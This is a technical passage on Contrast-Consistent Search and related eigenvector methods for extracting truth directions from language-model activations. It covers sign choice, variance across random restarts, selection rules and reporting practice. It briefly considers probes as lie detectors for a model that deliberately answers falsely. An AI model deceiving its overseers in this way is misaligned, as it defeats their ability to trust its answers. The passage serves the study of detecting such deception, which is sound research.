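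Negation can't do this because it works the same way in both directions. It turns true into false and false into true, and if we swap the names "true" and "false" throughout, that description doesn't change. The rule for "and" does change:

| A | B | A and B | A, names swapped | B, names swapped | Result, names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | false | false |
| true | false | false | false | true | true |
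| false | true | false | true | false | true |
| false | false | false | true | true | true |

The last three columns are the rule for "or", so a reversed probe would treat every "and" as an "or". Only the two middle rows help detect this, because "and" and "or" give the same result when both statements are true or both are false.

*Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, 2023) reports using conjunctive logic of this kind to make CCS fully unsupervised. This works only if the model evaluates the compound sentence, the result appears in the activation that the probe reads, and the probe carries over from simple to compound sentences without swapping true and false.

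The probe also has to be reasonably accurate. When a 71%-accurate probe puts two statements on opposite sides, their truth values differ only 59% of the time, assuming balanced statements and independent mistakes. At 90% accuracy, they differ 82% of the time. If the two statements have the same truth value, their "and" and "or" sentences do too, so these pairs weaken the signal without reversing it. Comparing the two sentences over many pairs is therefore safer than relying on "and" alone.

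Normalization can also remove the truth signal. This happens if every "and" question joins two statements from opposite sides and the means are computed from those same questions, because the right answer to all of them is "no". One remedy is to compute the means from other "and" questions, half joining two statements from the high side and half joining two from the low side. If the probe is accurate, the right answer to half of these is "yes", whichever side means "true". The "or" questions need separate means, computed in the same way.

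### How CCS handles compound sentences

*CCS on compound sentences* tests how well probes generalize to compound sentences. Its compound questions join answers to TruthfulQA questions with "and" or "or" and ask whether the result is correct. The three sets, each with balanced right answers, contain 1,634 simple questions, 1,564 with "and" and 1,591 with "or". The table shows mean accuracy in percent for CCS probes trained only on the simple questions and for untrained probes.

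| Test questions | Llama 2 70B, CCS | Llama 2 70B, random | Llama 3 70B, CCS | Llama 3 70B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 76 | 60 | 76 | 65 |
| "And" | 75 | 58 | 75 | 57 |
| "Or" | 64 | 56 | 61 | 55 |

The probes did almost as well on "and" questions as on simple ones, but much worse on "or" questions. Logistic regression reached about 97% on both kinds of compound question, so the poor results on "or" are probably due to the CCS probes.

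The post suggests that "or" gives poor results because it has two meanings. "A or B" can mean that at least one statement is true or that exactly one is. This ambiguity should matter less when choosing a sign, because that method joins statements with opposite truth values. Exactly one of them is true, so the combined sentence is true under both meanings.

These results are encouraging for "and", but they don't establish that the sign carries over from simple questions. Random probes with a fixed sign would average 50%, so their higher scores imply that the scoring used whichever sign gave the higher accuracy. If the sign was chosen separately for each test set, a probe could reach 75% on "and" questions while putting the true ones on the side where it had put the false simple ones. That error would make the conjunction method choose the wrong sign.

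The post also proposes building the logic into the loss by adding these terms, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two simple statements:

"and" loss = (p_and − p₁p₂)²

"or" loss = (p_or − p₁ − p₂ + p₁p₂)²

With p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0, p_and = 0 and p_or = 1, both terms are zero. Reversing the probe changes these values to 0, 1, 1 and 0 and raises each term to 1, so the two probes no longer have the same loss. The product p₁p₂ is the right probability for "and" only when the statements are independent. For example, if a statement has probability 0.5, joining it to itself with "and" should still give 0.5, but the product is 0.25.

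These terms might also replace the confidence loss. Burns at first doubted that "and" and "or" constraints alone could exclude useless solutions, but later decided that the idea had a reasonable chance of working. Combined with the consistency loss, the new terms do rule out constant outputs, because a probe that always outputs k satisfies the consistency loss only at k = 0.5, while the new terms require k to be 0 or 1.

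### Settling the sign with a few labels

A simpler solution is to label a few questions. Run the probe on them and keep the reading that gets the majority right. If the probe is 71% accurate under the correct reading, a single labeled question picks the wrong one 29% of the time. With five questions, the vote fails when the probe gets three or more wrong:

10 × 0.29³ × 0.71² + 5 × 0.29⁴ × 0.71 + 0.29⁵ ≈ 0.15

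The table gives the chance of choosing the wrong sign, in percent, for probes of different accuracy.

| Labeled questions | 60% accurate | 71% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 29 | 10 |
| 5 | 32 | 15 | 0.9 |
| 11 | 25 | 7 | under 0.1 |
| 25 | 15 | 1 | under 0.1 |

An odd number of questions avoids ties. The questions should cover different topics because the calculation assumes independent mistakes. 25 rewordings of the same question count for little more than one. Even if a random tenth of the labels are wrong, 25 labels leave only a 4% risk of choosing the wrong side for the 71%-accurate probe.

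Weak probes need far more labels. Reducing the risk of choosing the wrong side to 1% takes about 130 labels if the probe is 60% accurate and about 540 if it is 55% accurate. A probe that needs hundreds of labels for this is probably not worth using.

Choosing the sign on one set of labeled questions and measuring accuracy on another brings the coin-toss baseline back to 50%, but random probes can still score higher. A random probe that is 64% accurate with its better sign would average about 62% if a majority vote on 25 labeled questions chose the sign. Untrained probes should therefore go through the same procedure as CCS.

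### When nobody can judge the hard questions

Choosing the sign takes only one bit of information, which can come from labels on easy questions. CCS can therefore still serve its purpose of answering questions for which people have no reliable labels. The labels choose between two finished probes and can't change the direction of θ found in training. A human misconception in the labels can lead a supervised probe to learn it, but here it can only add wrong votes to the choice of sign.

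*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* distinguishes between using labels to build the pairs, to find the axis and to orient it. Its own pairs required knowing which version of a sentence was correct. CCS can build a pair by adding "Yes" and "No" to a question without knowing the answer, and it finds the axis without labels. Orientation can then be the only step that uses labels, with a few easy ones to set the sign.

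The approach works only if the same side means "true" for easy and hard questions. This condition fails for the axis that reversed on negated statements. Twenty-five easy affirmative facts would almost certainly have given it the right sign for affirmative statements, but it would then have ranked negated ones almost exactly backwards. The easy questions should therefore match the hard ones in template, polarity and type of answer. Separate votes on affirmative and negated questions can also detect this failure. If the two votes disagree, the probe needs replacing, because no single sign can be right for both.

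Labels on easy questions also can't distinguish truth from what people believe, because the two agree there. A probe that tracks human opinion would pass the vote and then repeat human mistakes on the hard questions. Using the labels for more than the vote might help. Canavan and colleagues tested hybrid methods that look for prominent features in the hard data and use labels from an easier task to exclude irrelevant ones. The hybrids sometimes did better than other approaches, but not reliably.

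Another option is to use the model's own answers as labels. Suppose prompting gives the right answer 60% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of those of a 71%-accurate probe. The two then agree on 54% of questions when the sign is right, and a majority vote over 400 questions picks the right sign about 95% of the time. But if the model deliberately answers most of the questions falsely, the vote will pick the wrong sign, so a few facts that people can check are a safer source of labels for detecting lies.

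## Why results change between random restarts

Two CCS runs on the same data can produce a probe and its reversed copy, and a few labels are enough to tell which is which. They can also produce probes with largely unrelated directions. Schouten and Bloem trained 30 probes on one dataset, changing only the random starting weights, and accuracy ranged from 48% to 94%. A reversed copy of the 94% probe would score 6%, so the 48% probe must have a different direction.

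### The training recipe

Burns and colleagues trained their probes as follows:

1. Add an extra entry of 1 to every normalized activation, so that the weight on this entry acts as the bias b.
2. Draw a random weight vector and scale it to length 1.
3. Minimize the loss for 1,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, using AdamW, a version of the optimizer Adam with weight decay.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are ten trained probes.
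5. Keep the probe with the lowest loss.

None of this needs labels. Burns and colleagues even chose the learning rate without them, picking one that consistently gave low losses. Mallen and colleagues also kept the run with the lowest loss out of ten, but used the L-BFGS optimizer.

Farquhar and colleagues drew each of the m starting weights with a standard deviation of 1/√m, which also gives the weight vector a length of about 1. They used the whole training set at every step, so only the starting weights were random, and any difference between two of their CCS runs comes from those weights.

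### Why the starting weights matter

Logistic regression has a convex loss, meaning that the loss halfway between any two settings of the weights is never higher than the average of the losses at those settings. A convex loss has no separate valleys, so training reaches the same minimum from any start.

The CCS loss isn't convex, as a single contrast pair shows. A probe that gives the pair scores of 3 and −3 has a loss of 0.002, and so does the same probe with every weight negated. Halfway between the two probes, all the weights are zero, so both probabilities are 0.5 and the loss is 0.25.

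The min operation in the confidence loss creates the valleys because it pushes down only the lower probability in each pair. The sign of θ·d, where d is the pair's displacement, determines which text has the lower probability, so at the start this depends on chance.

We can see the effect in the approximation for small weights, where the average loss is about 0.25 − ⅛ × mean of |θ·d|. Let sᵢ be 1 if θ·dᵢ is positive and −1 if it is negative. Then |θ·dᵢ| = sᵢ(θ·dᵢ), and the steepest way down is along

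⅛ × mean of sᵢdᵢ

If the sᵢ were correct labels, this direction would point from the average false text to the average true one, as in a standard supervised method. CCS instead uses the probe's current answers as the labels. The first answers are random, and as the probe moves toward them, its answers for some pairs flip. Training settles once the answers stop changing, and different random starts can end with different answers.

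### A case with two features

Suppose truth contributes ±1 to one coordinate of x⁺ and a distractor contributes ±2 to another. The two are unrelated, so all four combinations are equally common. Each x⁻ has the opposite values, and the bias stays at zero. If the probe puts weight u on truth and v on the distractor, the score of x⁺ is ±(u + 2v) in the half of the pairs where the two features have the same sign and ±(u − 2v) in the half where they have opposite signs.

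If u and v are positive, the disagreeing pairs have scores closer to zero, where the sigmoid is steeper, so they affect the weight updates more. If u is larger than 2v, moving their scores away from zero requires more weight on truth and less on the distractor. If u is smaller than 2v, it requires less weight on truth and more on the distractor. Training therefore increases the lead of whichever feature contributes more to the score at the start, and the probe ends up following that feature.

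The table shows four starts of length 1. The angle is 0° when all the weight is on truth and 90° when it is all on the distractor. The two score columns are for pairs in which x⁺ is true.

| Starting angle | Weights (u, v) | Score of x⁺, features agree | Score of x⁺, features disagree | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | (0.97, 0.26) | 1.48 | 0.45 | 100 |
| 25° | (0.91, 0.42) | 1.75 | 0.06 | 100 |
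| 30° | (0.87, 0.50) | 1.87 | −0.13 | 50 |
| 60° | (0.50, 0.87) | 2.23 | −1.23 | 50 |

Between 25° and 30°, the score in the disagreeing pairs changes sign, and the confidence loss starts pushing down the probability of the other text. The run that starts at 30° ends up following the distractor, even though it began with more weight on truth.

The boundary is at 26.6°, where u = 2v. A random starting vector is equally likely to point at any angle, so about 30% of runs find truth. That share would be 50% if the distractor were as prominent as truth, and 6% if it were ten times as prominent.

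### How much runs differ in practice

The table gives the lowest, median and highest accuracy of Schouten and Bloem's 30 probes on Llama-2-7b, in percent.

| Dataset | Answer word | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 / 100 / 100 | 92 / 92 / 92 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 / 99 / 99 | 99 / 99 / 99 |
| Cities | 99 / 99 / 99 | 98 / 98 / 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 / 94 / 94 | 92 / 93 / 93 |
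| IMDB film reviews | 86 / 87 / 88 | 87 / 88 / 89 |
| EntailmentBank | 84 / 86 / 87 | 48 / 93 / 94 |
| SNLI | 49 / 86 / 90 | 81 / 85 / 93 |
| COPA | 51 / 55 / 68 | 47 / 47 / 52 |
| RTE | 46 / 50 / 61 | 45 / 57 / 68 |

The starting weights hardly matter on the first five datasets but matter a lot on the last four, though not always at both token positions. EntailmentBank is stable at the answer word and unstable at the period, while SNLI is more stable at the period, so changing the token can remove or create the instability. The unstable datasets are the ones where no single contrast clearly stood out.

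They also report means and standard deviations, such as 71% ± 14 for SNLI at the answer word and 82% ± 16 for EntailmentBank at the period. These seem to come from a separate set of runs, since the mean for EntailmentBank at the answer word is 79%, below the minimum of 84% in the table. A mean can be far from the accuracy of every individual probe. If half of the SNLI probes scored 57% and half 85%, the result would be 71% ± 14.

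Farquhar and colleagues' distractor experiments show such double peaks, and two of their results also fit the two-feature case. On DBpedia topics, the right answer lay along the first principal component and the added "Banana" or "Shed" along the second. Some CCS runs still found the added word, so some random starts can lead the probe to a less prominent feature. When the prompt to Chinchilla stated Alice's opinion about a film review, the double peak disappeared, as one would expect if her opinion was much more prominent than the review's sentiment.

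### Do different runs find the same direction?

Fry and colleagues trained 20 CCS probes for each of 20 combinations of activations and dataset, and measured the cosine similarity between the probes' weight vectors (1 means identical directions). The average was 0.78, compared with 0.02 for random directions. It was between 0.84 and 0.88 for DeBERTa and for UnifiedQA's encoder and decoder, but only 0.53 for GPT-Neo.

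Two probes can give identical answers even if their weight vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Suppose the two vectors share a component of length 2, and each also has its own random component of length 1 in directions where the activations hardly vary. Their cosine similarity is 0.8, but the random components have almost no effect on the scores.

Here are some of the individual results:

| Activations and dataset | Cosine similarity between runs | CCS accuracy (%) | Supervised ceiling (%) |
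|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA decoder, IMDB | 0.99 | 93 | 92 |
| UnifiedQA encoder, RTE | 0.97 | 52 | 71 |
| DeBERTa, Amazon | 0.95 | 95 | 95 |
| UnifiedQA decoder, Amazon | 0.84 | 94 | 94 |
| DeBERTa, AG News | 0.70 | 50 | 94 |
| GPT-Neo, IMDB | 0.63 | 62 | 82 |
| GPT-Neo, Amazon | 0.30 | 60 | 88 |

Agreement between runs is a fairly good sign of accuracy, and measuring it requires no labels. In nine of the 20 combinations the similarity was above 0.9, and CCS was at least 71% accurate in eight of them. In the other 11, its accuracy exceeded 66% only once. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the ninth combination, RTE on UnifiedQA's encoder, all the runs found nearly the same direction, and it was no better than guessing, although a supervised probe reached 71%.

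*What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find* reports similar directions across ten seeds, but only for datasets on which CCS was accurate. In another experiment, Roger found 20 perpendicular probes of similar accuracy, so many good directions exist. Since unconstrained runs don't scatter among them at random, training must favor some over others.

### Does the lowest loss pick the best run?

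Keeping the lowest-loss run makes sense if runs differ because some of them got stuck at a poor solution. A probe whose loss stays near 0.20 may have learned nothing, so discarding it does little harm. Selecting by loss also requires that, among the runs that did not get stuck, a lower loss means a more accurate probe.

That assumption fails in the two-feature case, because keeping the lowest-loss run favors whichever feature fits best. At a length of 3, the truth probe has a loss of 0.002 and the distractor probe a loss of 0.000006. A single run finds truth 30% of the time, but the lowest-loss run out of three finds it only 3% of the time. The lowest out of ten practically never does, because at least one run will almost certainly have found the distractor. If truth were the more prominent feature by the same factor, keeping the best of ten would find it almost every time.

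The published evidence on the rule is mostly indirect. Burns and colleagues reported no test losses. Roger found accurate probes with high test losses, so a high loss doesn't rule out a good probe. Fry and colleagues' overconfident BoolQ probe shows the reverse problem, but they compared an encoder with a decoder, not one restart with another. Their result is more relevant to Burns and colleagues' use of the loss to choose between encoder and decoder activations.

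The CCS loss approximates Schouten and Bloem's ratio of inconsistency to variance, so the ratio gives a rough idea of which runs the lowest-loss rule would keep. On EntailmentBank at the period, the direction with the best ratio is 90% accurate, so the rule would probably have excluded the 48% run. On COPA at the answer word, the direction with the best ratio is 52% accurate, while the most accurate CCS run reached 68%. The rule would probably have discarded that run, because sentiment makes a cleaner contrast than the right answer does.

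Probes can overfit, so it is better to choose between restarts by held-out loss than by training loss, ideally after rescaling each θ by its own best constant. Neither step helps if the distractor is also present in the held-out questions.

Selecting seeds is much safer with labels, because the validation loss then measures errors on the actual task, whereas the CCS loss measures only how cleanly the probe separates the two texts in each pair. Even with labels, the gain may be small. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained each type of probe with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. Compared with the median seed, this lowered test loss by 0.008 on average, with a median reduction of only 0.003. The choice of probe architecture mattered far more.

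### Reporting one run or all of them

Burns and colleagues' results are for a procedure of ten runs plus a selection rule, which is fair to test if users will follow the same procedure. Farquhar and colleagues reported every seed to find out how robust the method was. This showed that almost half of the Chinchilla probes had learned Alice's implied opinion about companies. If they had reported only one selected probe, CCS would have seemed either never to learn her opinion or always to learn it.

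Selecting the run with the lowest loss also makes error bars misleadingly small. If one solution nearly always has the lowest loss, repeating the whole procedure gives nearly the same accuracy each time, even if individual runs vary widely. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* used the original hyperparameters and reports a spread of 0.003 or less for CCS on each of its three benchmarks. If those hyperparameters included the ten restarts, this spread is weak evidence of how stable a single run is.

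Reporting the most accurate seed is worse than either, since choosing it requires test labels. On COPA at the answer word, the reported accuracy would have been 13 points above the median.

### Layer and model type

Variation between layers can matter as much as variation between seeds, and the best layer can be selected in the same way as the best seed. Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default, but they also tested every second layer and found that CCS did better in the middle of T5 and UnifiedQA than at the end. Both models have an encoder followed by a decoder, so their middle layers include the last encoder layers. This fits Roger's finding that the last encoder layer worked best in UnifiedQA. He suggests that information builds up through the encoder because the decoder uses it, whereas GPT-J may discard whatever doesn't help predict the next word.

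Mallen and colleagues found that early layers contain little information and late ones generalize unpredictably, so their rule is to choose the earliest layer whose AUROC on validation data exceeds 0.5 by at least 95% of the best layer's margin. If five layers have AUROCs of 0.55, 0.70, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.84, the best layer's margin is 0.40. The cutoff is then 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88, and the third layer is the first to reach it. The validation data need labels, but these can come from easy questions. Canavan and colleagues instead chose the layer where CCS did best on ordinary maths problems, then used the same layer for the versions with distractors.

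CCS has often done badly on autoregressive models such as GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which generate text from left to right. Burns said the reasons were not well understood. Bashkansky and colleagues investigated the causes and report improving CCS on these models, replicating earlier work by Belrose and Mallen.

The runs on GPT-Neo disagreed partly because there was little for a probe to find. Even supervised probes reached only 58% on BoolQ and 56% on RTE. That doesn't explain the disagreement on Amazon reviews, where supervised probes reached 88%, CCS got 60% and the runs had a cosine similarity of just 0.30. The choice of layer may also have contributed, since Fry and colleagues read the last layer, where Roger found CCS on GPT-J most sensitive to the final words of the prompt.

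Processing text from left to right can't fully explain CCS's poor results. CCS fell about 18 points short of the ceiling on RoBERTa, which doesn't process text this way, and about 16 points short on GPT-J, which does. Llama-2-7b also processes text from left to right, yet all 30 of the probes Schouten and Bloem trained on a middle layer reached at least 98% on cities, a simple dataset. If CCS does poorly on an autoregressive model, it is therefore worth trying the middle layers before giving up on the method.

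### A reporting protocol

1. **Fix the layer and token first.** Choose them on a separate dataset, or report every layer tried. Otherwise the spread across seeds describes only the most flattering setting.

2. **Train at least 30 probes.** If a tenth of all starts lead to a second solution, ten runs have a 35% chance of missing it, 30 runs 4% and 50 runs 0.5%.

3. **Record the loss and accuracy of every run.** Keep the training loss, the held-out loss and the accuracy, with the sign chosen on separate labels. Report the minimum, median and maximum, and plot accuracy against held-out loss. The plot shows whether the lowest loss would have picked a good run. If the losses form two groups, the runs have probably found different solutions, and this is visible without labels.

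4. **Measure agreement between runs.** Fry and colleagues recommend comparing answers as well as weight vectors. For each pair of runs, count the share of held-out questions on which they agree, and use one minus this share if it is below half, since one run may be a reversed copy. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with PCA in a similar way, against the agreement expected if their mistakes were independent.

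5. **Look for groups.** Suppose 20 of 30 runs agree with one another on 95% of questions, the other ten do too, and the two groups agree with each other on only half. The runs have then found two unrelated features. Averaging all 30 would mix them, and keeping the larger group would favor the feature that captures more starts, which needn't be truth. Twenty-five easy labeled questions can usually settle the matter, since a 90% accurate group would get about 22 or 23 right and a group that follows an unrelated feature about 12 or 13.

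6. **Merge runs that give the same answers.** Burns suggested, in a reply to Roger, using a probe's answers to divide the examples into two groups and taking the difference between their means as a new direction. Runs with identical answers then produce exactly the same direction, apart from its sign, so any remaining differences between the new vectors reflect differences in the answers.

7. **Change the data too.** Repeat the runs on another random sample of training questions. Seeds measure only the effect of the starting weights, and 30 identical results on one sample can still differ from those on the next. The size of the test set also limits precision. With 400 test questions, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 1.5 points even if every seed gives the same answers.

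## Closed-form methods that need no restarts

The direction CCS finds depends on its starting weights because gradient descent can settle in different local minima of the loss. Several other methods use the same contrast pairs but calculate θ as an eigenvector, so the same data always give the same direction, apart from its sign.

An eigenvector of a matrix M is a nonzero vector θ that M only multiplies by a number μ, called its eigenvalue, so Mθ = μθ. If M is symmetric, the length-1 eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue maximizes θᵀMθ among all vectors of length 1. Any objective built only from squares and pairwise products of the scores can be written as θᵀMθ. The CCS loss can't, because it includes a sigmoid and a min operation.

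Two quantities are enough to describe most of these methods. For a θ of length 1, let A = θ·x⁺ and B = θ·x⁻ be the scores of a pair's normalized activations, and average over all pairs:

size S = mean of (A² + B²)

opposition O = −2 × mean of AB

S is large when the texts lie far from zero along θ. O is positive when the two texts of a pair tend to lie on opposite sides of zero, and negative when they tend to lie on the same side. O cannot exceed S, and equals S only when the two scores in every pair are exact opposites.

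### The top principal component

The simplest is the crude method that Burns and colleagues compared with CCS. They call it contrastive representation clustering via the top principal component, or CRC-TPC:

1. Normalize the activations as for CCS.
2. Subtract x⁻ from x⁺ in each pair to get the displacement d.
3. Average the matrices ddᵀ over all pairs and take the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.
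4. Answer according to the sign of θ·d.

The table gives Burns and colleagues' mean accuracies in percent. The last column is for a related method, bimodal salience search.

| Model | CCS | CRC-TPC | Bimodal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1 | 65.7 | 63.6 |
| DeBERTa | 78.5 | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| GPT-J | 61.7 | 60.8 | 61.9 |
| T5 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 67.4 |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1 | 78.8 | 80.0 |
| T0 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 79.0 |
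| Mean without T0 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 70.2 |

T0 was trained on most of the datasets, which is a good reason to exclude it from a comparison with prompting. That reason is weaker for comparing these three methods, since they all use the same activations. Excluding T0 also leaves out a model on which CRC-TPC scored 12 points below CCS.

Farquhar and colleagues cite Scott Emmons's May 2023 argument that the contrast pairs account for most of CCS's performance and the consistency loss may matter little, because standard unsupervised methods applied to the pairs reach 97–98% of CCS's accuracy. These percentages are high partly because guessing already gets 50% accuracy. Still, CRC-TPC's improvement over guessing is 95% of CCS's in the table.

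Farquhar and colleagues' results largely agree with Emmons. In every case they tested, CCS and CRC-TPC gave the same answer more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. The two methods can still find very different directions. On film reviews with DeBERTa, Fry and colleagues found that both methods were about 95% accurate, but their weight vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.06.

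Mallen and colleagues also credit Emmons with an explanation of why such a simple method works. It uses the same variance formula that explained why CCS favors prominent contrasts:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

After normalization, A and B each have a mean of zero, so the two variances add up to S and the last term is O. CRC-TPC therefore maximizes S + O, where S measures confidence and O measures consistency. Because the two have equal weight, CRC-TPC can select a feature with a very large S even if its O is negative.

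Burns and colleagues object instead that variance isn't an intrinsic property of a network. If we doubled the activations along one direction and halved the next layer's weights for that direction, the model would behave exactly the same, but CRC-TPC might return a different direction.

Bimodal salience search avoids this by looking for a θ that splits the displacements into two tight groups. It minimizes the sum of the variances of the negative and positive values of θ·d, divided by the total variance. Values of −2.1, −1.9, 1.9 and 2.1 give a ratio of 0.005, while −3, −1, 1 and 3 give 0.4. Rescaling θ doesn't change the ratio. But the search has no closed form, and Burns and colleagues ran it from 20 random starts.

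### The midpoint-displacement loss

Fry and colleagues let the balance between the two goals vary. For a θ of length 1, their midpoint-displacement loss is

L = λ × mean of (A + B)² − (1 − λ) × mean of (A − B)²

A + B is twice the score of the pair's midpoint, and A − B is the score of its displacement. λ lies between 0 and 1. The mean of (A + B)² is S − O and the mean of (A − B)² is S + O, so minimizing L is the same as maximizing

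(1 − 2λ)S + O

At λ = 0 this is CRC-TPC. At λ = 0.5 the size term disappears, leaving only the opposition term. At λ = 1 the objective is O − S, which depends only on how close A + B is to zero, so it has the same weakness as the consistency loss alone.

Fry and colleagues trained with this loss by gradient descent and kept the best of ten runs. The restarts aren't necessary because, for a given λ, the solution is the top eigenvector of (1 − λ) mean(ddᵀ) − λ mean(ccᵀ), where c = x⁺ + x⁻.

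They used labels to choose λ, testing a grid of values and keeping the one with the highest training accuracy. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five datasets.

| Activations | CCS | CRC-TPC | λ tuned on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder | 68.6 | 73.8 | 74.1 |
| UnifiedQA decoder | 83.1 | 75.3 | 81.8 |
| DeBERTa | 77.4 | 86.1 | 87.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 55.1 | 57.4 | 59.0 |
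| Mean | 71.1 | 73.1 | 75.6 |

Without using labels, CRC-TPC beat CCS by two points on average, nearly half of the tuned method's lead. But it did better in only nine of the 20 combinations of activations and dataset, and its average depends on a few very large gains, such as 83% against 50% for DeBERTa on AG News. On UnifiedQA's decoder, it did worse than CCS on all five datasets.

No single λ would have worked everywhere. The best values on UnifiedQA's decoder were between 0.71 and 0.89, but the best value was 0 in five of the other 15 combinations. Suppose one feature gives scores of 5 and −1 (S = 26, O = 10) and another gives 3 and −2 (S = 13, O = 12). The first has the higher objective at λ = 0 (36 to 25) and the second has the higher objective at λ = 0.5 (12 to 10), so the right λ depends on which feature is truth.

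Fry and colleagues also tuned λ to match CCS's weight vectors instead of the labels. The tuned λ was always at least 0.9, and the average cosine similarity with CCS was 0.63, compared with 0.78 between CCS runs. So CCS behaves roughly like a method that penalizes a direction for size unless opposition makes up for it.

### VINC-S: adding paraphrases and labels

A statement's truth doesn't depend on its wording, so a truth probe should give similar scores to paraphrases. EleutherAI built this into a method called VINC-S, which stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. Each question appears in several wordings. The method averages the activations of x⁺ over these wordings, does the same for x⁻, and calculates S and O from the averages. It then maximizes

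αS + γO − βW + δG

W measures how much a text's score varies between wordings. G, which is optional, measures the gap between the mean scores of labeled true and false texts. The weights α, β, γ and δ are zero or positive.

Suppose one direction has S = 10, O = 10 and W = 1, and another has S = 14, O = 12 and W = 9. Without paraphrases, the score is S + O, so the second direction scores higher, with 26 against 20. With paraphrases, W is subtracted, and if all three terms have a weight of 1, the first direction scores higher, with 19 against 17.

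Every term is quadratic in θ, so the solution is again a top eigenvector. If α = γ and the other weights are zero, the method reduces to CRC-TPC on the averaged activations. If only G is used, it reduces to a standard supervised method that takes the difference between the mean activations of true and false texts.

EleutherAI tested VINC-S on Mallen and colleagues' models, fitting probes on easy "Alice" questions and testing them on hard "Bob" ones. Averaged over all layers, the best VINC-S settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.630 for the difference in means and 0.611 for CRC-TPC. Those settings were the best of many combinations tried, so some of their small lead may be luck. EleutherAI judged the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful and found that paraphrase invariance might be slightly useful at most.

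The best settings all kept S and left out O, which seems to contradict the idea that contrast pairs work because of opposition. This may be because EleutherAI read the activations at the answer word, where the contrast between the two texts is often among the highest-variance directions anyway, so S alone can be enough to find it. S is much less reliable at a later token.

CCS-Lib's default method, VINC, is the version without labels. Laurito and colleagues note that it takes less time to train than CCS.

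### Contrastive eigenproblems

Schouten and Bloem (November 2025) start from the idea that the variance of the displacements is only informative relative to the variance of the texts themselves. Let Σ be the average of x⁺x⁺ᵀ + x⁻x⁻ᵀ, so that θᵀΣθ = S. They make the comparison in two ways:

difference version: (mean of ddᵀ − Σ)θ = μθ

ratio version: (mean of ccᵀ)θ = ρΣθ

The difference version maximizes (S + O) − S, which equals O. The ratio version minimizes ρ = (S − O)/S, which is equivalent to maximizing O/S. This ρ is the ratio of inconsistency to variance that accounts for most of CCS's performance on the datasets where CCS is stable.

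**A case solved by hand.** Here are four pairs of normalized activations with two coordinates each.

| Right answer | x⁺ | x⁻ | Displacement d | Sum c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (−2, 9) | (−3, 1) | (1, 8) | (−5, 10) |
| yes | (6, −7) | (−1, −3) | (7, −4) | (5, −10) |
| no | (−6, 7) | (1, 3) | (−7, 4) | (−5, 10) |
| no | (2, −9) | (3, −1) | (−1, −8) | (5, −10) |

Averaging over the four pairs gives these matrices, with a semicolon between rows:

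mean of ddᵀ = [25, −10; −10, 40]

Σ = [25, −30; −30, 70]

mean of ddᵀ − Σ = [0, 20; 20, −30]

The eigenvalues of the last matrix satisfy μ² + 30μ − 400 = 0, or (μ − 10)(μ + 40) = 0. For μ = 10, the first row requires −10θ₁ + 20θ₂ = 0, so θ points along (2, 1). The dot products of (2, 1) with the four displacements are 10, 10, −10 and −10, so all four answers are right.

The ratio version finds the same direction, (2, 1). Every sum in the table is perpendicular to it, so ρ is 0, its lowest possible value.

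CRC-TPC uses the first matrix, whose eigenvalues are 45 and 20. The eigenvector for 45 is (1, −2). It gives the displacements −15, 15, −15 and 15, and half the resulting answers are correct.

| Direction | S | O | S + O (CRC-TPC) | O/S | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), truth | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, −2), shared content | 85 | −40 | 45 | −0.47 | 1.47 |

Both texts in each pair share the content along (1, −2), but it is four times as strong in x⁺ as in x⁻, so it doesn't fully cancel in the displacement, and CRC-TPC picks up the remainder. The other two methods reject this direction because the two texts' scores along it have the same sign.

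The eigenvalue of greatest magnitude here is −40, which belongs to the shared content. EleutherAI warns that the same can happen with its own matrix. Some fast routines return the eigenvalue of greatest magnitude by default, so the code must specify the most positive one.

The difference version is the midpoint-displacement loss with λ fixed at 0.5. The ratio version is the same loss with λ = 1 − ρ/2, where ρ is the smallest ratio in the data. At this λ, the loss is S − O − ρS, which is zero for the chosen direction and can't be negative for any other. If ρ is 0.1, λ is 0.95, within the range that Fry and colleagues found closest to CCS. The ratio version sets λ from the data alone, which Fry and colleagues had left as future work.

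### How they compare with CCS

This table gives accuracy in percent at the period token of Llama-2-7b, from Schouten and Bloem's experiments.

| Dataset | CCS median | CRC-TPC | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92 | 56 | 93 | 94 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities | 98 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| IMDB film reviews | 88 | 87 | 89 | 88 |
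| EntailmentBank | 93 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| SNLI | 85 | 81 | 87 | 87 |
| COPA | 47 | 49 | 48 | 47 |
| RTE | 57 | 58 | 58 | 56 |

On the first five datasets, where restarts hardly matter, both new versions match CCS closely. On the last four, they fall within the range of the CCS runs. Each version gives a single result instead of a spread, but that result isn't always good. At the answer word on SNLI, the median CCS run got 86%, the difference version 82% and the ratio version 73%.

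CRC-TPC's failures on comparisons, cities and Amazon reviews limit Emmons's argument. At the answer word, CRC-TPC matches CCS on all three datasets, so the contrast pairs are nearly sufficient there. It fails one token later, where the same pairs need an objective that discounts shared content.

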